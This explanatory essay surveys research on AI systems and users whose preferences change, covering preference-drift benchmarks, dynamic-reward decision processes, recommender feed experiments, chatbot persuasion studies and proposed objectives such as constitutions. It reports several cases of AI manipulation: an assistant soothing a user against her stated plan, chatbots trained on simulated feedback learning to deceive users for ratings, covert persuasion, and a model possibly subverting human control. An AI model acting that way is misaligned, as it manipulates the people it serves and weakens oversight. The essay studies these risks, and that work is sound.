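Separate reward functions account for the difference between Ruth's and Omar's preferences, but not for the difference between Ruth's morning and evening choices about salad. If the system knows only that a choice was Ruth's, those choices still average out to zero. *One Adapts to Any* explicitly assumes that a user's preferences stay the same while the system adapts to them, and calls changing preferences an open challenge, partly because the available datasets are snapshots. *P-GenRM* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for inferring a fixed persona for each user. Tests of AI assistants have often assumed fixed preferences too. According to *BeliefShift* (2026), they check whether an assistant remembers what a user said, but not whether it is still true.

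A simple way to handle change is to ignore old data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) studies how to train language models on comparisons when preferences drift, and one method it considers uses only comparisons from a recent window of time. If Ruth switched permanently from salad to chips in June, a system trained only on her July choices would learn her current preference. But a short window leaves few choices to learn from, and a window of several days wouldn't help with a preference that reverses every evening.

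People's preferences may also change without their making any new choices that an assistant can see. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tracked 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement is probably noise, since people rarely give the same answers twice, but the results suggest that ordinary events can change what people want within weeks.

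The researchers used these figures to simulate six months of conversations between 360 users and an AI assistant. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but mentions only the new job. An AI model then has to pick which of five responses suits her now. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. When the models were wrong about a preference that had changed, they chose the response that fit the old preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly across the four wrong responses.

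Change was only part of the difficulty, since the models were just 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. That comparison also used only questions that five models had got wrong without the conversations. A test of two newer models on 200 changed preferences provides better evidence. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, these scores rose by 22 and 11 points. This suggests that the models often failed to infer the new preference from the event but could use it when the user stated it.

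It isn't obvious that an assistant should always make that inference. At least two of three people picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases after seeing the user's old preference and what the user had said about the event, so the intended answers are usually sensible guesses. But some new chief executives still enjoy Socratic discussion. An assistant that asked whether their preference had changed after the promotion would serve those users better than one that assumed it had.

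Li and colleagues write the user's reward as R(x, r; uₜ), where x is the conversation, r is the response, and uₜ is the user's state at time t, including her current preferences. The function R stays fixed while uₜ changes, much as Stigler and Becker treated changes of taste as changes in a stock of skill. Li and colleagues also have to specify what changes uₜ. In their simulation it is always a life event, such as a new job or a diagnosis, and never something the assistant said.

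## AI systems that can change the preferences they are scored on

An assistant can also change what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she later asks for fast food. Its developers trained it to maximize users' future satisfaction, and in training it scored higher when it soothed people's worries about their health than when it kept urging them to eat well. It therefore soothes Alice, who ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. The assistant has served her well by her final preferences but badly by her original ones, since it did the opposite of what she asked.

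### A decision process that includes the person

Reinforcement learning usually treats a system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The system earns a reward R(s, a, s′), and the function R never changes. The goal of training is to find the behaviour with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the *horizon*.

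Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything about the person that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, an action can change θ as well as s, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same burger can therefore have two scores, one from Alice as she was and one from Alice as she is now.

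Their main example has one state of the world and two possible conditions of a man named Bob. At each step a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. If it shows him one, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his ordinary self. He scores the two actions like this:

| | Ordinary Bob | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| System does nothing | +10 | −100 |
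| System shows a conspiracy theory | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because ordinary Bob hates it, and each later one scores +100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system therefore scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one.

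Ordinary Bob would score those three steps at −300. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to like them, while the other Bob wants to see them even if he goes back to normal. No behaviour is best under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*.

Most people will side with ordinary Bob. In another example, Diana is lying tired on the couch with her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but exercise gives her energy, and energetic Diana wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone can't get both answers from a rule that uses only these scores.

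### Why one larger reward function isn't enough

A developer could treat Bob's preferences as one more fact about the world, as Li and colleagues did with their users and as Stigler and Becker did with skill. The developer would then have a single fixed reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), with Bob's preferences among its inputs.

But the developer still has to fill in its values. Bob is ordinary before the system shows him his first conspiracy theory and a conspiracy theorist afterwards, so the entry could be −100, his evaluation before, or +100, his evaluation after. The natural choice is to use the preferences he has when the system acts, but that rule favoured changing him.

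Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can reproduce any rule for scoring whole histories, if each state records everything that has happened so far. Such a process can therefore express any answer to the question of whose evaluation counts, so using one doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column gives the best-scoring behaviour if Bob starts as his ordinary self and the horizon is at least three steps.

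| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | With Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence him | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Influence him | Ignores what the person wanted earlier, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Can hold people to preferences they would have outgrown |
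| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Gives no credit for helping people develop better than they would have alone, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Do nothing | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
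| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the developer | Depends on the version | The developer has to know which version is right |
| Improvement by every reachable reward function | Every version the person could become | Do nothing | Often rules out everything except inaction |

Developers often use one of these objectives without having chosen it. Recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time use something like real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Training a chatbot on human comparisons is closer to final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it. The chatbot can then gain by flattering them or hiding information. Learning a reward model once and optimizing it for a long time resembles initial reward. (These matches all depend on simplifying assumptions.)

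Real-time reward aims to please people at every moment, so it adds up scores from before and after their preferences change. This requires a common scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction both times, yet the real-time objective favours influence, because the system can then score 20 at most steps instead of 5. The later scores are the earlier ones with 20 added, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard they represent the same preferences. Unless the extra 20 measures something real, such as happiness, the system would be interfering with the person for no benefit.

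Correcting Bob's scores doesn't clearly fix the problem with the real-time objective. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps ordinary Bob should score the first item at −10,000. But the other Bob could then raise his own scores, and there is no obvious point at which the two should stop.

Initial reward avoids this contest by ignoring any preferences Bob might develop later. However, if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward function, the system scores best by keeping him one. If he lost interest, the system would draw him back in, regardless of what he then wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his reward function later may not help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories. In a less extreme case, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. To score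 well by his initial standards, the chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Maximizing initial reward can also move people away from their initial preferences. Derek, whose case Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximizes initial reward would urge him to become a poet and keep him in that life, although his later self would score every step at −10. Maximizing natural-shift reward has the same result, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition.

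The last objective in the table allows influence only when every version of the person agrees that the result is at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Of the behaviours that pass this test, it rules out any that is worse for one version than another passing behaviour and no better for the rest. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. With Bob, Diana and Derek, the system is only allowed to do nothing.

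Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective for an AI system serving people whose preferences change. They also note that people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it. That is some reason to hope that AI assistants can be acceptable, though friends can usually talk things over and rarely influence millions of people at once.

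### How far ahead a system looks

Influencing Bob benefits the system only after two steps, so a shorter horizon seems safer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, one action permanently changes the first into the second, and nothing happens by chance. Suppose also that the system can earn a higher average real-time reward after the change than is possible without it. Then, at a long enough horizon, every best-scoring behaviour changes the person's reward function.

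The proof works because the loss from the change is fixed while the gain keeps growing. If changing someone's preferences loses C in total reward but raises the average reward by g per step, the change gives a higher total reward over any horizon longer than C/g. For Bob, C is 200, because the first conspiracy theory scores −100 instead of +100, and g is 100 − 10 = 90. The change therefore gives a higher total after 200/90, or about 2.2, steps. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is the same.) If the change lost 10,000 and raised the reward by only 1 per step, it would still give a higher total after 10,000 steps.

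So an AI system can score higher by influencing people even if they are hard to change. But the theorem assumes that people give higher scores once they have changed, and many kinds of influence probably don't have that effect.

A system with a short horizon can also be rewarded for influencing people, as with clickbait. Suppose Ruth trusts a news app that shows her one story a day. An ordinary story scores 5 and a misleading headline scores 8, but after she falls for a misleading headline, she trusts the app less and every later story scores 1. A system that looks one day ahead picks the misleading headline. Over ten days it scores 8 + 9 × 1 = 17, while ordinary stories would have scored 50. A system that planned for all ten days would avoid clickbait at least until the last day.

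YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to raise its score through slower strategies, such as making people addicted to the site, so the change may replace one kind of influence with another.

Developers also can't always tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly deploy such a system, record how long people watch, and retrain it on those records, it ends up behaving as though it had planned the whole session, provided its predictions are accurate enough. This happens even though choosing one video at a time looks short-sighted, because the system's predictions come to depend on which videos it would recommend later, and it learns which first video leads to a long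 run of others.

### Whether real systems act on the incentive

An objective has an *influence incentive* if every best-scoring behaviour makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects. Suppose an assistant scored only on how cheap its meals are keeps ordering lentils, and Ruth comes to love them. The objective has an influence incentive even though her taste never affects the score. A narrower definition, from Tom Everitt and colleagues, counts only cases where the system could gain by controlling the preferences. The broader definition seems better for deciding what to monitor, since Ruth's tastes change whether or not the system gains from it, but meeting it is a weaker reason to suspect a system of manipulation.

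A system with an influence incentive also may not influence people in practice. Its training may never produce the best-scoring behaviour, and real people may be harder to change than Bob.

In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by language models, and some of the chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. Developers therefore can't assume that ordinary training won't produce such strategies. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how easily real people's preferences would change or how long the change would last.

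Social media platforms have the feedback loop that the theory requires. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) explains that their recommendations shape the behaviour they use as new training data. To see whether this loop changes people, researchers need to vary the recommendations at random.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 4,965 active users of X in the United States. Each user had either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the site more. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to think the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable.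 The experiment detected no effect on which party people identified with.

Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. This is a better explanation than the idea that feeds don't matter, which many people inferred when earlier experiments on Meta's platforms also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off.

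So a feed can have a lasting effect on opinions. But the experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm raised engagement by changing opinions, as a system acting on the incentive in Bob's example would. Conservative and activist posts may just attract more clicks from people whose views stay the same.

A lasting change in behaviour may not reflect a change in preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from what users did during the campaign and changed their feeds, and users continued to use the platform more after the campaign ended. Much of what had changed was the list of items they were offered, but an observer who saw only their behaviour might conclude that the campaign had changed their tastes.

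*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment that showed certain kinds of titles more often to eight groups of about a million users each, for five weeks. Differences in viewing during those weeks would measure how much people's viewing depends on what the site shows them. To test whether tastes had changed, researchers could then give every group the same recommendations again. Any differences that remained would be better evidence of changed tastes, though people might also just have learned about shows they would always have liked.

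### How much chatbots can change people's minds

Chatbots can make arguments as well as choose what to show. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The models moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had chosen the topics and done paid research, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared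 with an unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI by 21 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of the models' advantage over the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

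Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These participants had agreed to a long conversation with someone trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some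 of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, that would have meant a shift of about 1 percentage point from the covert arguments and 21 from the conversation. (The 1-point estimate has a margin of error that includes zero.)

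Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did see the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for the arguments saw them more than twice as often as users with few, but were no more persuaded. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

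Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Clickbait can put users off in a similar way. A company that trained its chatbot to keep users for years would have some reason to avoid influence that users would notice.

An AI system might produce a shift larger than 1 percentage point. The researchers told the chatbot which view to argue and to be discreet, but nobody trained it by rewarding it when users changed their views. A system trained that way could learn which methods work on which people, and it could influence views on subjects other than basic income. Most people rarely debate policy with a chatbot, however, so the large effects in persuasion experiments probably overstate what happens in daily life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside such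 studies. That counts against dramatic effects, but a 1-point shift would be almost impossible to notice without a control group.

### Changed opinions and changed preferences

Hackenburg et al. and Velez et al. both asked about support for policies, which depends on what people expect a policy to do as well as on what they care about. Neither team set out to measure whether people's underlying preferences had changed.

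A changed survey answer could reflect a change in beliefs or in preferences, as with the investors who had lived through a crash. A chatbot could turn Omar against a basic income by convincing him that people would work much less, or by persuading him to care less about poverty, and his survey answer would be the same either way.

The evidence so far fits changed beliefs somewhat better than changed preferences. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's views shifted more when they heard more factual claims, and most of the shift faded within months, as it might if they forgot the claims. But a long list of claims could also impress people who don't take in any of them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI could make people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but not more confident. People can lose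 that confidence without any change in what they want.

When a system learns from ratings or clicks, a change in a person's preferences and a change in her beliefs can have the same effect on its score. If Ruth gives a meal a higher rating, the assistant's score rises by the same amount whether she has come to like the food or has wrongly come to believe it is healthy. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in beliefs usually shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but current methods for learning rewards mix the two. One possible solution is to score each action as the person would if her beliefs were correct, so that deceiving her wouldn't raise the score.

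This could also help explain why Bob and Diana seem so different despite having the same scores. If Bob likes conspiracy theories because he has come to believe false ones, correcting his beliefs might restore his ordinary preferences. Diana may know exactly what exercise does for her and still want different things when she is tired than when she is energetic, so the trainer couldn't work out which of her preferences to follow by correcting her beliefs.

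## Objectives that do not assume fixed preferences

Researchers and AI companies have proposed several targets for systems that serve people whose preferences change:

| What the system aims at | How to work it out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What people would want after learning and reflection | Predict their conclusions | Reflection may not lead everyone to one place |
| The norms of a role, such as assistant | Have the people affected agree on them | What people agree to depends partly on what they already want |
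| Well-being, with limits on how far preferences may move | Compare the person with how she would otherwise have developed | The answer depends on the comparison and the measure |
| A user's values as society's norms change | Keep the model of the user up to date, and weaken its pull when norms move | Someone has to decide which changes are worth following |
| Written principles that people can revise | Train a model on them and correct it | General principles leave hard cases to judgement |

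### What people would want if they knew more

Tony went to Bella Napoli because he wrongly thought Pizza Vesuvio was closed. He has an *informed preference* for Vesuvio, meaning he would choose it if he knew the facts. To identify this preference, an assistant has to estimate what Tony believes and what he likes, replace the false belief, and predict his new choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extending this approach to reflection. A system could model people as thinkers with limited time and predict what they would come to want if they thought harder.

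Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed doing something like this for humanity as a whole. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then build its utility function from the desires on which these idealized people converged. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, prefers this to programming in one moral theory, because that would run into philosophical and ethical difficulties at once.

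"Knowing more" has a fairly clear meaning for Tony, because the restaurant is either open or closed. But being "more like the person he wishes to be" depends on what someone already wants. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may wish he trusted official sources even less, and an AI that granted this wish would move him further from ordinary Bob.

What people end up preferring may also depend on the order in which they learn things. Suppose Ruth is unsure whether to stop eating meat. If she reads about slaughterhouses before she spends a summer on a well-run farm, she may become a vegetarian and see the farm as an exception. If she goes to the farm first, she may keep eating meat and see the slaughterhouses as the thing to fix. Either way, she could end up knowing the same facts and being content with her conclusion. Telling the AI to let her reflect for longer wouldn't help it choose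 between the two conclusions. Economists who try to purify preferences of mistakes have the same problem.

People may also reach different conclusions. Suppose that, after ideal reflection, all of 100 people want to prevent famine, but they split 55 to 45 on how much inequality to accept. If the AI acts only on unanimous desires, it has no guidance about inequality. If it follows the majority, 45 people get an objective they would reject even after ideal reflection. The LessWrong Wiki lists the possibility that people's desires won't converge as one of the plan's two main problems, along with the enormous difficulty of carrying it out. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the paper obsolete almost as soon as it came out.

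An assistant has little reason to extrapolate Ruth's wishes about groceries. She knows whether she wants rice, a wrong delivery does her little harm, and she can correct the order next week. An assistant that bought what an idealized Ruth would eat would probably make more mistakes than one that followed her list.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think appealing to informed preferences doesn't work for genuine changes of value, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

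A good assistant, in their account, doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It lets a person's values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them, and it respects other people's interests. It also recognizes that a person's values can take priority over her latest request. This priority seems to favour reminding Alice of her plan to eat healthily over soothing her worries about fast food.

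Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do some of this without describing it that way. When annotators judge which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful, they are applying a standard rather than reporting which one they would enjoy, and their answers are evidence of what that standard requires. A developer can then teach a model how to assist people separately from teaching it what each user likes.

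This approach still needs someone to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate standards they can justify to one another. They don't think a majority should always win. Most users may say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but a fair procedure might give copyright holders a veto. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, it might be better to give more weight to the people it harms.

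These negotiations still depend on preferences, because people propose and accept rules partly according to what they want. Suppose 70 of 100 users want an assistant to obey their latest request, while 30 want it to hold them to their earlier plans. A rule that lets each user choose in advance which requests will bind her could satisfy all 100. But it gives priority to an earlier preference, which can be hard to defend when someone has thought carefully and changed his mind, as in Parfit's example of the young socialist.

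When people can't reach an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms those people *would* agree on. Predicting a hypothetical agreement is hard for some of the same reasons as predicting the result of ideal reflection. Still, a few rules are probably easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome, since people with very different ideas of a good life can agree that an assistant shouldn't lie to them. Over time, AI systems may also change what people expect of an assistant. For example, annotators used to flattery may come to rate it as helpful.

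Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework. People doing these things can usually say how much more they would pay for a better product or a shorter journey. A shopping assistant's role is mostly to get a shopper what they want within their budget, so the norm for that role is to follow the shopper's preferences.

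### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose to govern how they do so. Their system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being throughout its interaction with her, subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, leave her with a history she endorses at the end, limit its influence on her preferences, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

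Some of these constraints would be risky alone. A system could reduce the conflict between Ruth's wish to write a novel and her wish to watch television by getting her to give up on the novel, and she might endorse the result afterwards, like the fox who no longer wants the grapes. Much therefore depends on the limits on influence, which Kanwal and Tran define by comparing the system with a baseline:

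gap at time t = d(average preferences with the system, average preferences under the baseline)

Here d measures distance, and the averages are over the ways things might turn out. The gap must never exceed a limit δ, and the gaps summed over time must total no more than a budget B.

Suppose a news feed lowers Ruth's taste for long articles from 5 to 4, 3 and then 2 on a ten-point scale over three weeks. The developer sets δ at 2 and B at 5. Whether the feed is acceptable depends on the baseline:

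| Baseline | Ruth's taste under the baseline | Largest gap | Total gap | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 6 | No |
| A typical rival feed | 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| A good librarian | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 12 | No |

A developer who picks the rival feed as the baseline can excuse a good deal of influence by saying that everyone else does it too. But if the baseline is the librarian, even leaving Ruth alone would break the limits, because with no feed her taste would stay at 5, which is 3 below the librarian's result by the third week. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that in education it might be a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

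How much a feed has changed Ruth also depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose one feed shifts four of her tastes by 1 point each, while another shifts a single taste by 3. If the developer adds up the shifts, the first feed has changed her more, by 4 to 3. If the developer uses ordinary straight-line distance, the first feed has changed her less, by 2 (the square root of 4) to 3. Under both measures, a 1-point shift in her taste for crisps counts as much as a 1-point shift in her taste for honesty.

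Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits how far they are from the baseline. If Ruth's taste would stay at 5 without a feed and δ is 2, a feed could move her taste from 3 to 7 in one week without breaking the limit. Yet a feed that moved her taste away from 5 by 0.1 a week would break the limit after 20 weeks. To control speed, a developer would have to compare how much her preferences move each week with how much they would have moved without the feed.

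Averaging can also hide large changes. If a feed has an even chance of moving Ruth to 1 or to 9, her average is still 5, so the measured gap is zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would give 4. That change to the formula is easy, but the developer would still have to estimate Ruth's preferences and how they would have developed without the feed, and no one can observe either directly.

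Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest another way to weaken a system's incentive to change people. The system could rank its options within each context but treat results from different contexts as incomparable. If ordinary Bob and Bob the conspiracy theorist counted as different contexts, the system would have no reason to prefer one Bob to the other. But it would also have no reason to avoid changing him by accident, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

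Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so simpler models may be enough where the influence is small and brief. A route planner that Ruth uses twice a week is unlikely to change what she cares about. Tracking her preferences for months to check would be more intrusive than the planner.

### Keeping up with changing norms

An assistant might also hold people back while the society around them changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026) studies this with a mathematical model and simulations of 1,000 users, each with a personal AI assistant. The model represents each user's values as a list of 60 numbers. A second list represents the values that currently work best in the user's society, and it can change gradually or suddenly.

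With the default settings, a user's values move at each step 5% of the way towards society's current norms, as she learns from experience, and 5% of the way towards the average of her neighbours' values. They also move 10% of the way towards her assistant's estimate of them, because the assistant keeps appealing to the values it has learned. The assistant then moves its estimate 10% of the way towards her actual values. Tomašev and colleagues varied the strength of the assistant's influence, its learning speed, the strength of social ties and how much the norms changed.

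They call the pull *alignment strength* (α), though it really measures influence. If norms drift steadily at speed v, a user ends up behind them by

lag = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

where λ is the assistant's learning speed and w is the user's. At the default settings, with v = 0.002, the lag is 0.08. It would be 0.04 if the assistant had no pull, so the assistant doubles it. If the assistant learned five times as fast, the lag would be only 0.048.

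The user may not notice, because her assistant always stays close behind *her*. The distance between them is v ÷ λ, or 0.02, no matter how strong the pull is. In the model, people use an assistant as long as it seems to share their values, so she would use hers more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

After a sudden change in norms, users with strongly influential assistants took much longer to recover, especially if the assistants learned slowly. In one simulation of only 150 steps, users with a pull of 0.5 seemed stuck with their old values, but the paper's stability proof implies that they would eventually catch up if norms then stayed still. At the default learning speeds, the remaining distance would eventually halve about every 14 steps with no pull, 32 with a pull of 0.1, and 89 with a pull of 0.5.

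The delay can also spread to society if norms depend partly on what people value. Suppose norms move 5% of the way towards the population's average values at each step, in addition to an outside push. Norms then change at half the speed of that push when assistants exert no pull, and at a third of its speed with the default pull.

Strong influence predictably does harm in this model, because the assistant can only pull people towards their past, while their success is measured by how closely they match current norms. The more useful result is that faster learning removes much of the harm. Tomašev and colleagues also propose weakening the pull whenever a user falls behind, but a real assistant would have to know what the user was falling behind. If the user's society were becoming crueller, adapting slowly would be good. The researchers acknowledge that their model does not distinguish such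 a change from a healthy one.

If norms don't change, v is zero and so is the lag, no matter how strongly the assistant influences its user. An assistant that learns how Ruth likes her files organized can therefore rely on her past choices without holding her back. She would probably find constant adjustment annoying.

### Written principles and human correction

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document gives reasons for most of its instructions. Anthropic expects that giving reasons will make training more likely to produce good values, according to its announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*.

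*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to consider a user's immediate request, her deeper goals and her long-term flourishing, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. Claude shouldn't flatter her or encourage her to rely on it in ways she wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, for instance, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve. The document says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and it lists manipulation among the things people often see as corrosive. It also asks Claude not to tell even white lies and, by default, not to share its opinions on contested political topics.

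These instructions are a sensible response to systems that maximize clicks or ratings, but they don't settle every conflict between a person's earlier and later wishes. When Alice asks for fast food after telling her assistant to refuse, respecting her autonomy could mean honouring either request. Asking what she would endorse on reflection again raises the question of which Alice does the reflecting. Askell and Carlsmith leave much of this to the model's judgement, which they think adapts better to new situations than strict rules do, though it is harder to predict and check.

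OpenAI relies more on explicit instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a *chain of command*, in which a model prioritizes the company's firmest rules, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company also promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

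Ranking instructions by who gave them can settle a conflict between Alice and the app's developer, but not one between two of Alice's requests. If her latest request always took priority, she would get the fast food, even if the assistant had talked her into wanting it. The promise about time on the site also requires someone to judge which time is beneficial, and a user's clicks are poor evidence of that.

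A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude’s new constitution* reports that some people consider obedience safer, because a model with long-term goals might decide it has to subvert human control for the greater good. Askell and Carlsmith try to prevent this by ranking human oversight above the model's other values, since training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. This seems a reasonable precaution, but it works only if the model has that priority.

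Both companies expect to revise their documents, so people can correct a principle that turns out to harm users. When preferences can change, this matters more than any particular sentence in the documents. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes and the public can send feedback, but staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI has also released test scenarios for checking whether its models follow the specification. A short scenario can reveal that a model flatters a user, but not that a year of its advice has changed what she wants. To detect that, a company would need to run randomized comparisons over months, as researchers have done with social media feeds.

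Shared principles could also make people more alike. Tomašev and colleagues model a constitution as a fixed set of values that pulls on every assistant. Suppose two groups would settle at +1 and −1 if left alone, and the constitution is at 0. If it pulls on the assistants as strongly as their own users do, with the other settings at their defaults and no contact between the groups, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. The model treats a constitution as a single position that everyone drifts towards, but a principle such as respecting people's right to run their own lives may leave them as different as before. The effect therefore probably depends on the principles.

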